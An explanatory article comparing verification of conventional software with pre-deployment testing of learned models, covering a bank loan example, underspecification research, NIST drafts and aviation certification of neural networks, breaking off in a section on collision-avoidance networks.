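# Testing learned AI systems before deployment, and how it differs from verifying conventional software

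## Specified programs and learned models

Pre-deployment testing means checking a computer system, or a new version of one, before anyone relies on it. For most of the history of computing, people wrote a program's rules line by line, and software engineers designed their testing methods for such programs. Many current systems, including face recognition, medical risk scores and chatbots, come from machine learning instead. Their developers collect examples and run a procedure that fits a large set of numbers to them. The result, called a learned model, is still a program, but nobody wrote its rules, so testers have had to find other ways to judge whether it is fit for use.

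The example here is an imaginary bank, with invented figures, that runs both kinds of program. One program calculates the tax to withhold from the interest the bank pays savers. The other forecasts which loan applicants will fail to repay.

### The tax program

Work on the tax program starts from a specification, a written statement of what a program must do for every permitted input. Suppose the rule is that a saver owes nothing on the first $1,000 of interest in a year, 20% on the part between $1,000 and $5,000, and 40% on anything above $5,000. A tester can then work out the right answer for any amount by hand. The tax is $0 on $800 of interest, $400 on $3,000, $800 on $5,000 and $1,200 on $6,000. Each pair of an input and its expected output is a test case. The tester runs the program on each input and checks whether the output matches the expected one.

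Suppose the programmer has misread the top band and charges 40% of the whole sum once it passes $5,000. The program is right on $800, $3,000 and $5,000, but for $6,000 it returns $2,400. A single failed case shows that the program is wrong, and because the code has a separate line for each band, the tester knows where to look. In a code review, a colleague who compares the code with the rule might catch the mistake without running the program.

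Testers can also use the code to reason about amounts they haven't tested. Within each band, the program's output is a linear function of the amount. If a reviewer has confirmed this from the code, correct outputs for two amounts in a band show that the outputs for all other amounts in it are correct. Engineers must then check that the tests haven't missed any code, so they measure structural coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches and conditions that the tests exercise.

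A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to judge whether an output is right. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain the idea with a small function that returns true for leap years. Run on the year 1900, it returns false. To judge that answer, the tester must know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. For the tax program, the oracle is the written rule. It could also be a second program written by an independent team, an earlier version that people trust, or a human expert. Sometimes a tester has only a partial oracle, such as the requirement that more interest must never lead to less tax. Mughal and Bilal care most about whether an oracle provides evidence to support a disputed verdict. Few oracles do this better than a specification, because anyone can inspect it.

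Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it serves its intended purpose in its intended setting. The distinction comes from the ISO 9000 quality standards, and it is kept in NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a standard on testing AI. NIST points out that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the user and the use. The tax program might match its rule to the cent and still be wrong for the bank if half the savers live abroad and fall under a different tax law. Verification would miss this problem, but someone who knew the customers would notice it.

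### The loan program

Nobody can write the corresponding rule for loans, one that gives the right answer for every applicant, because repayment depends partly on events that have not happened yet. An experienced loan officer can list what matters, such as income, existing debt, missed payments, and years in the same job, but cannot turn that list into such a rule. The bank instead uses its records of 50,000 old loans. Each record contains what the bank knew about the borrower when it made the loan and a label, which is the recorded outcome (repaid or defaulted).

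Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, put the difference in terms of logic: programmers build conventional code deductively, from rules to cases, whereas developers of learned systems work inductively, from cases to rules. In the simplest version the developers fix the form of the calculation and leave its numbers open. Each applicant gets a score

s = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × missed payments + w₄ × years in job,

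and the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into an estimated probability of default between 0 and 1. The numbers b and w₁ to w₄ are the model's parameters. Training begins with arbitrary values. The training program compares p with the recorded outcome across thousands of loans, nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeats this until further nudges gain almost nothing. The bank then picks a cut-off, for instance flagging everyone whose estimated probability exceeds one half. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, stacks many layers of such sums, and its parameters can run into the billions.

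Before training, the developers shuffle the records and divide them into three sets. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes training data, used to fit the model, from validation data, used to tune the settings of the training procedure, and test data, used to check the result. ("Validation" here does not have its ISO meaning.) The bank might use 32,000 loans for training, 8,000 for tuning and 10,000 as its held-out test set, the labelled examples that developers keep out of training to estimate the error rate. They have to keep them out because a model with enough parameters can reproduce the outcomes of its training loans almost perfectly and still be poor at predicting new ones.

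A test set becomes less reliable as developers reuse it to tune a model, because the more settings they try, the more likely one is to fit that data by luck. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) therefore recommends leaving some data untouched for one final test.

Engineers can and should review the training program's code for mistakes, but that code contains nothing about borrowers and would run just as well on records of crop yields. Seca notes that a learning algorithm can be free of bugs and still produce a model that departs from what its makers wanted, because in machine learning the data take the place of the oracle, and the data may misrepresent the problem. Seca's example is an opinion survey that reaches only voters with landline telephones.

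So the bank runs the finished model on the 10,000 held-out loans and finds 300 wrong forecasts, an error rate of 3%. Unlike the $1,200 figure, this one has no pass mark, so the bank has to decide whether it is good enough. If 8% of borrowers default, a one-line program that predicts repayment for everybody is wrong 8% of the time, so the model is an improvement on that.

### What an error rate is worth

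The 3% is an estimate, and its precision depends on how many cases stand behind it. If the test loans are a random sample of the loans that the model will meet, the standard error of the rate, its typical distance from the true value, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is now the error rate and n the number of test cases. With p = 0.03 and n = 10,000 this comes to √(0.03 × 0.97/10,000), or about 0.0017. By convention statisticians go about two standard errors either way, which gives a range that catches the true rate in roughly 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. Here that is 3%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points.

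With 3 errors in 100 cases the rate is the same, but the standard error is ten times as large and the margin grows to about 3 points. The formula also becomes slightly unreliable, because it puts the lower end of the range below zero. An exact calculation puts the true rate between 0.6% and 8.5%. A bank that tested its model on 100 loans could not rule out that the model was no better than predicting that everyone repays. Making the margin ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many cases, and for very rare failures the number of cases needed becomes impractical.

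The 3% error rate is also an average, so it doesn't show how errors are distributed among borrowers, and testing more cases doesn't fix this. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 test borrowers have less than two years of credit history, and that the model is wrong about 100 of them, an error rate of 20%. The other 9,500 borrowers account for the remaining 200 errors, a rate of 2.1%. Borrowers with short credit histories are then more than nine times as likely as the others to get a wrong forecast, but the overall rate is still 3%, the same as if the errors were spread evenly.

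In the tax program, unequal treatment of this sort would have to be written into the code, and a reviewer would find the line that charged one class of savers more. The loan model has no such line, because its parameters apply to everyone alike. Its poor performance results from how those parameters combine with files that contain little information. Testers must therefore look for bias and weak spots in a learned model by calculating the rate for each group separately, which is called disaggregated testing.

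Splitting the test results by group makes the error estimate for each group less precise. With 500 borrowers, the 20% error rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to show that something is wrong. But a test set of 100 loans would contain about five such borrowers, and there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that the model would get all five right, leaving the problem undetected. The tester also has to think of checking that group. Ten yes-or-no facts about a borrower define 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 loans would average fewer than ten per combination.

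Even a precise result, broken down by group, holds only for borrowers like those in the test set. If the bank opens branches near universities, borrowers with short credit histories might rise from 5% to 20% of applicants. The overall error rate would then rise from 3% to 5.7%, even though the model and its error rate in each group had not changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two forms of shift over time: data drift, a change in the mix of inputs, as at the new branches, and concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Concept drift would occur in a recession, when people with the same incomes and debts default more often. Zhang and colleagues note that test data usually fail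 to represent future data fully, which is one of their reasons for continuing to test after release.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020), a large study mostly by Google researchers, showed why the best held-out score is not enough to choose well among candidate models. The study defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally good held-out performance. The held-out test cannot distinguish these models, so arbitrary details of the training run determine which one the developer gets. The differences between them can matter a great deal under new conditions.

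The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is how long that person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% for the first pair and under 5% for the second. Fitting the early data more carefully can't settle which pair is right. That requires outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

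To find out whether the same thing happens in large neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies had the same data, code and settings, and differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. Their accuracy on the standard held-out images was nearly identical, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on the same images, damaged in various ways at the highest severity. They ran the same tests on 30 copies of BiT, a larger and stronger model. These copies shared one pre-trained starting point and differed only in the last stage of training.

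| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The fall in the averages is ordinary distribution shift and is unsurprising at this level of damage. The evidence for underspecification is the spread between supposedly identical ResNet-50 models, shown in brackets, which is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on clean ones. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about ten points apart. Luck in the choice of test images cannot explain that gap, because the formula above gives a standard error of under 0.2 points for the 50,000 images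 of the standard ImageNet test. A developer could not have picked the sturdier models in advance either, since D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a model's score on clean images and its score on damaged ones. Even on clean images, two ResNet-50 models with the same accuracy gave different answers 16% of the time.

The medical experiments partly answer the objection that nobody deploys a classifier on badly pixelated photographs. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again varying only the seed, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more from one another on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was small (287 images, against 3,712), which would widen the spread anyway, but the researchers allowed for that and still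 found a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave about equally reliable risk estimates on each of the four familiar cameras but not on the fifth. A similar experiment with skin photographs gave weaker evidence. Accuracy on one skin type varied between copies by more than sampling noise would readily explain (p = 0.03), but the researchers had examined four skin types and called the result exploratory.

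Unwanted associations also varied with the seed. The researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their seeds, and trained them to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed well with human ratings, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how much closer each version rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. These differences tracked the actual share of women in each profession only loosely in some versions, with a correlation of 0.3, and quite closely in others, with a correlation of 0.7.

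Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of failure, in which the fault is in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn on the lesions they already thought malignant. Any model that fits those data well will share the fault. With underspecification, a good model and a bad one can both fit the data, and training may produce either. A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to the procedure that produced it. If the bank retrains its loan model next year with the same code, it will need to test the result as a new program.

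The group proposes stress tests as a remedy. A stress test evaluates a model on inputs that the tester designs or selects to probe a particular requirement. The tester may compare error rates across groups, draw the test data from a deliberately different source, such as a new camera, or run a paired test, which changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. To write a stress test, somebody has to state a behaviour that the model ought to have, which brings back something like a specification.

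These experiments are now history as far as the models go, and nobody should read the percentages as a guide to current systems. Researchers have kept using the idea. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer study, starts from the same three kinds of stress test and cites a further way to detect underspecification, which is to compare the explanations that models from one training procedure give for their predictions. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, worked out what it means for the everyday claim that a new medical imaging model beats an old one. An earlier analysis, which they extend, had put the chance of a false claim above 5% in 86% of the image-classification papers it examined, without allowing for seeds at all. Sanchez and colleagues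 add the variation between seeds to the usual standard error:

SE² (with seeds) = SE² (from test cases) + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations that models A and B show from one seed to the next. The test-case term shrinks as the test set grows. The seed terms do not. With δ at one percentage point for each model, which is about what published studies of medical imaging suggest, the seed terms alone come to 1.4 points, and A needs a lead of some 2.3 points over B before the chance of a false claim drops below 5%, even on an infinitely large test set. In their simulations, which use realistic test sets, the required lead is above 3 points.

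Sanchez and colleagues' point about overall variation may be too pessimistic for large systems, because they drew it from studies with fewer than 200 test cases each. They expect overall variation to be smaller on larger test sets, as it was in the ImageNet experiment, but they think variation within subgroups may remain substantial.

### Deciding what to test

Appendix B of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (January 2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, lists fourteen ways in which the risks of AI differ from those of conventional software. Some, such as privacy and the environmental impact of computing, have little to do with testing. Several others describe in general terms the problems already illustrated by the loan model: the training data may not represent the intended use or may become outdated, changes during training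 may fundamentally alter performance, and models may need more frequent maintenance because of drift.

Two entries are central to the tester's problem. One is that "the ground truth may either not exist or not be available", where ground truth means the fact that the output should match. The bank knows whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. If the old loan officers were too hard on some group, the files contain few loans to that group and no record of the good loans the bank failed to make. A held-out test set from the same files has the same gap. The 3% is therefore an error rate for people the bank used to approve, but the bank means to use the model on everyone who applies.

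The other entry is "Difficulty in performing regular AI-based software testing, or determining what to test". NIST says this is because AI systems are not subject to the same controls as conventional code development. A fuller reason is that in conventional work the specification is also a list of things to test. For the tax rule, the tester checks three bands and the two boundaries between them. Without a specification, the tester has to draw up the list and won't test anything left off it, such as the short credit history in the loan example.

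The appendix lists headings without evidence, so it cannot establish how much worse any of these problems is for AI. However, its complaint that software testing standards for AI are underdeveloped can easily be checked against later events. More than three years later, NIST is still drafting such standards. Its plan for a general standard on AI testing and verification is still a draft outline on its project page. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, that consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge". In August 2026 it released another draft for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*.

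### How much of the contrast holds up

Textbook comparisons tend to overstate the difference between conventional software and learned models. Zhou's account is typical in saying that conventional testing relies on deterministic behaviour and clear oracles, and that machine learning violates both assumptions. Marijan and Gotlieb likewise treat non-determinism as intrinsic to learned systems, meaning that the same input can give different outputs on successive runs.

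A learned model can be as deterministic as a conventional program. Once training stops, the loan model's parameters are fixed numbers and its forecast is a piece of arithmetic, so the same application always gets the same score. Each of the 50 ResNet-50 models was also a fixed function, although chance affected how the researchers trained them. Learned systems do vary from run to run if their operators keep training them on new data, or if, as with most chatbots, the software picks each next word partly at random. Large models on parallel hardware can also vary slightly because the order of additions affects rounding. But many conventional programs vary too, for instance when the result depends on which of two requests arrives first.

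Test oracles are also less clear for conventional software than the comparison suggests. Mughal and Bilal write that for most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Engineers write a program to simulate the airflow over a new wing, for example, because they do not know the answer. Software researchers called such programs "non-testable" long before the current wave of machine learning, as Marijan and Gotlieb acknowledge. Their stronger point is that learned systems make this difficulty routine.

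Specifications also have gaps. The tax rule above does not specify whether the holders of a joint account each get a $1,000 allowance or share one. It also doesn't cover fractions of a cent or interest that the bank later takes back. A programmer will settle these questions somehow, perhaps without noticing, and a tester who reads the rule the same way will pass the result. Once someone notices a gap, the tax office can add a sentence to the rule and the programmer can add a line to the code. But adding sentences to the loan officer's list would not turn it into a rule for predicting who will repay.

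A learned model can have a partial specification. For example, the bank might require that an extra missed payment never lowers the estimated risk. In the simple formula above, checking that w₃ is not negative confirms this for all applicants. For small neural networks, it is sometimes possible to prove such properties mathematically over whole ranges of inputs. NIST considers such formal verification not generally achievable for large models, and it warns people who receive evaluation results that many findings will be only probabilistic.

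The two still differ in how testers draw conclusions about cases they have not tried. With the tax program, testers can reason from the code. One line covers the whole band, so what holds for a few amounts holds for the rest. Testers of the loan model mostly have to reason from a sample. The test loans resemble future loans, so the average should carry over, which gives testers a rate for the whole population but no assurance about any single applicant.

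A well-known British program does not fit neatly into either category. In the 1970s a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote it to do the first screening of applicants, hoping to save time and make the process more consistent. The staff member studied how the school's human assessors chose and adjusted the program until its gradings agreed with theirs in 90% to 95% of cases. From 1982 the school used it for all first-round screening. In 1986 two of the school's own doctors reported their suspicions to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission found that the program classed applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", largely by name and place of birth. Being classed as "non-Caucasian" worsened an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by about 3. As many as 60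 people a year may have been denied an interview for these reasons.

This was conventional software, with weights that a person had chosen and the investigators could read. But the author had derived those weights from past decisions, as a training procedure would, and had used the same decisions as the oracle. By that standard, 90% agreement with a prejudiced panel was a good test result, even though the program marked down foreign names. The school's admission figures would not have revealed the discrimination, since it took more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools did. A number in the program, next to a label that anyone could understand, put the discrimination beyond dispute. If the school had trained a neural network on the same files, it could have had the same agreement with the panel and the same 60 lost interviews a year, but the investigators would have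 had no such number to read.

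## A neural network in the cockpit: advising cruise altitude

Aviation regulators expect a manufacturer to account for all the code in a critical aircraft system, which makes a program without readable rules hard to approve. They use DO-178C, a 2011 standard for airborne software known in Europe as ED-12C. The standard has five levels, from A, where a software failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The more serious the possible failure, the more objectives the developer must meet. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through the objectives one by one to see which a neural network could meet.

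Much of the standard concerns traceability, the record that links each requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Developers start with high-level requirements, such as when a system should advise a climb. At the stricter levels, they refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from. The links help developers find requirements that have not been implemented and code that serves no requirement.

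Testers also write their tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would only confirm that the code behaves as written. After running the tests, engineers measure structural coverage. If no test executed a particular line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code contains something unintended.

### Coverage of a three-line program

DO-178C uses three measures of structural coverage. Suppose a system should advise a climb if the aircraft is able to climb and the new altitude would either save fuel or have smoother air:

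```
advise = no
if can_climb and (saves_fuel or smoother_air):
    advise = yes
```

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every line. One test with all three conditions true does this. Decision coverage also requires the "if" to be true in one test and false in another, so the tester adds a test with all three conditions false.

Now suppose the programmer typed "and" in place of "or", so that the program advises a climb only when it would bring both benefits. Both tests still pass, and statement and decision coverage are both complete. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. For the faulty line, that takes these four tests:

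| Can climb | Saves fuel | Smoother air | Required advice | Faulty program's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | **no** |
| yes | yes | no | yes | **no** |

The last two tests expose the mistake. MC/DC is also practical, because a decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. Level C software requires statement coverage, level B also requires decision coverage, and level A requires both plus MC/DC. Level D requires none of the three.

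### Recommended Cruise Level

A jet's most economical altitude changes during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter and as the winds change. Collins Aerospace, a large US maker of cockpit electronics, has a function called Recommended Cruise Level that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude, but it needs a lot of computation and aircraft computers have little to spare, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network.

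*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives the fullest account. Cofer works for Collins, so the account is partly the company's own. It describes the kinds of evidence Collins submitted but doesn't give the results.

Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. It only recommends an altitude and the pilot decides, so it falls under level D. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel the function was not a new capability. Collins wanted to test the certification path, and doing so took more than a year of work with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

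Level D had another advantage. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that it has no objectives for low-level requirements, which are the objectives a network can't meet. They propose that developers write the high-level requirements in ordinary words, treat the trained network as the detailed design, and test the finished program against those requirements. They found that a network that stops learning before it enters service can then meet every level D objective by standard methods. This result is useful, but it doesn't solve the problem of checking what is inside a network, because level D doesn't require that check.

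Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper. It described the network's design and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. It also described how Collins had collected and prepared the training data, and the tools and settings used in training. Collins included test results to show that the trained network was accurate and reliable enough for its purpose.

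The FAA settles novel certification questions through issue papers, which it agrees on with one applicant at a time. The issue paper for Recommended Cruise Level, numbered SP06883WI-Q, sets out which evidence would show that the network meets the airworthiness rules. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Although the network is one part of a larger system, it got no easier treatment. The issue paper is an agreement only on how to show compliance, so the equipment still needs approval before an airline can use it.

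Unlike most learned systems, this one performed a function that a conventional algorithm already handled. Testers could in principle run both programs on any flight condition and compare the answers, using the old program as the test oracle. This would give them as many labelled test cases as they had computing time for. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advises that test data should ideally come from the real world, but if a network imitates an accurate model, all of its test data may come from that model. The comparison would not catch a mistake in the old algorithm, because the network would have learned it too. Testers also could not use it for a network that recognises runways in camera images, since no conventional program does that job well enough to serve as the reference.

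### One test, full coverage

The coverage requirements apply again at level C, but they are almost useless for a neural network. The code that runs a network is short. It multiplies each neuron's inputs by weights, adds them up and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The same few lines run for every neuron, whatever the input. The only branch is the check for a negative total, and in a network of any size, a single run will include some neurons with negative totals and some without. MC/DC adds nothing, because that branch has only one condition. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an experiment in which "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage".

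A tester could see which tests to add for the three-line program because the missing ones corresponded to conditions in the code, such as smoother air. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, and usually no single weight or line of code represents smoother air. Cofer (2023) concluded in a presentation for Collins that coverage of a network cannot reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or a shortage of data. Traceability also fails, because neither the neurons nor the lines of code represent design choices that can be traced to a requirement.

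The quoted experiment comes from DeepXplore, a testing tool that Kexin Pei and colleagues published in 2017, and its authors proposed a replacement measure:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a chosen output on at least one test ÷ all neurons

DeepXplore took several networks trained for the same task and searched for slight changes to an input, such as darkening a photograph, that made the networks disagree and also activated neurons that earlier tests had not. The disagreement served as a partial oracle, because if two networks give different answers, at least one is wrong. The tool found thousands of errors, including cases where a driving network would have steered into a guard rail.

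These results showed that the search worked, but not that neuron coverage was the reason. Zenan Li and colleagues tested this in 2019 with natural inputs, and found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network got wrong. They suggested that the earlier successes came from searching for inputs that fool networks, not from the coverage. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test sets designed to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, made the inputs less natural, and skewed the tests towards particular outputs.

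One likely reason is that the measure counts neurons one at a time, although the output depends on how they combine. If 100 neurons can each be on or off, there are about 10³⁰ possible patterns, yet two well-chosen inputs could switch every neuron on at least once.

### Learning assurance

EASA's alternative is to examine the data and training as closely as code is examined under DO-178C. It calls this learning assurance and describes it most fully in a March 2024 concept paper. The developer must show, with confidence suited to the risk, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements and perform well on new data and under disturbances such as sensor noise.

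The work starts with the operational design domain, because engineers must know which conditions the data should cover before they can judge whether the data are complete. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. For a cruise-altitude function, a tester might split aircraft weight, altitude, speed, temperature and wind into ten ranges each, which makes 100,000 boxes. An empty box is a gap in the data unless that combination of conditions cannot occur. The method does not work for camera images because, as EASA concedes, nobody can list every possible background.

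The data must also reflect how often each condition occurs in service, and have correct labels and a known origin. Safety-related applications need a strictly held-out test set. If developers change the network after a poor test result, they may have to collect a new test set.

EASA requires developers to verify both the trained model and the version that flies. Engineers train the network on powerful computers, fix its weights, remove the parts used only for training, and convert the rest to run on the aircraft's hardware. The conversion can change the outputs slightly, for instance if the aircraft's computer rounds numbers differently. The developer must therefore rerun the test set on the converted model and explain any difference in the results. EASA does not accept networks that keep learning in service.

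The most mathematical objective asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may perform in operation than in development. In symbols, the developer wants

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ,

where E_in is the error rate on the training data, E_out is the error rate to expect in operation, ε is the largest acceptable gap between them, and δ is the acceptable risk that the gap is larger. EASA gives a classical bound from statistical learning theory:

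gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit and tends to grow with the number of weights. Even a tiny network might have d = 1,000. With 100,000 training examples and δ = 5%, the formula gives a gap of up to 23 percentage points, so a network that was wrong on 1% of its training data could be wrong on 24% of cases in operation. Guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point would take about 124 million examples. EASA accepts that for large networks such bounds are often too loose to be useful.

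Developers can get a much tighter bound from test data, but they have to collect many extra cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error rate measured on 10,000 held-out cases is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, however complicated the network is. Both bounds assume that future flights resemble the data, so neither is guaranteed to hold under distribution shift.

Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA's version is a W. The first downward stroke runs from requirements through data preparation to training, and the middle peak is the test of the trained model. The second downward stroke is the conversion of the model to run on the aircraft, and the last upward stroke covers the tests of the converted model, first by itself and then as part of the whole system.

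EASA still did not accept networks in the most critical systems. The 2024 paper initially excludes levels A and B, because there is little operating experience and some of the harder objectives have no agreed method of compliance. Conventional software at those levels must have decision coverage or MC/DC. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, EASA would accept only level D.

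### The European and US routes

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards first" and the American one "applications first". EASA published its first plan for AI in 2020, followed it with detailed guidance, and is now writing rules. In the meantime, it can handle individual projects through special conditions. The FAA started about two years later and works within its existing rules, adding new methods only where the old ones clearly fall short. It expects to learn from projects such as Recommended Cruise Level before it sets general standards. Both regulators have started with fixed models in less critical uses.

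They disagree more about what counts as good evidence. The FAA worries that the draft joint standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's expected error, the confidence in that estimate, the model's sensitivity to small input changes, and its behaviour outside its intended domain. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

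The underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found supports the FAA on this point, because it means a good process does not guarantee that each model it produces is good. But in its guidance, EASA also requires tests of the finished model and asks developers to check how much the result depends on the random starting weights, so the two approaches are more alike than their labels suggest. The FAA has also studied the European process in a joint research project with the Swiss company Daedalean. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the project assessed the W-shaped process on a network that guides landings.

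The FAA's method has produced agreement on what evidence one network needs for approval, but it settles only one case at a time. Bezzecchi and colleagues want regulators to publish more detailed policy papers on common uses so that other companies know what to expect. They also warn that having to satisfy two different systems could make some projects too expensive.

People in the field disagree about how much has to change. Ford told the panel that he saw no need to reinvent assurance, because engineers should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. That position is reasonable for an altitude adviser at level D. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport department's library, deals with more demanding uses, such as autonomous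 flight control and collision avoidance. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

### The position in late 2026

The standard that should bring the two routes together is still unpublished. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International, its American counterpart, has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. EUROCAE will publish the standard as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's guide to use cases is due in June 2027. The first edition of the standard will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, up to level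 C.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, wrote in September that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a new draft of its concept paper, which extends its coverage to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems that may operate with no person present.

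Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* (2024) that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. The FAA's issue paper for Recommended Cruise Level is an accepted method of compliance, but neither Evans nor Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the function is in airline service.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. When EASA (2026) described its work on AI to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, it listed guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product. The list was only a selection of its recent work, so it does not rule out an approval. At its own AI conference the same week, EASA showed ten systems chosen from 50 entries. One was a cockpit program from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare their options and, like Recommended Cruise Level, leaves the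 decision to the pilot.

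## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving what a network will do

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range. This is sometimes possible for small networks. Since 2017, the standard example has been a set of networks that tell drones how to avoid other aircraft.

### A lookup table as the specification

Large airliners must carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of a possible collision. Engineers designed its intended successors, the ACAS X family, to look up their advice in a table. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it advises turns to the left or right. To build such a table, engineers divide possible encounters into a grid of situations. A program then calculates a score for each advisory in each situation, weighing the risk of a collision against needless alerts.

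The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 GB, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), and there was concern that certified aircraft computers could not hold it. Developers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. Their early prototype has 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB, and researchers still use it as a test case.

The system has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
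- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory

The last two inputs determine which of 45 networks to use, one for each combination of nine time settings and five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through 300 neurons in six layers, and produces five scores, one per advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), weak left, and weak right, both at 1.5° per second, and strong left and strong right, both at 3° per second.

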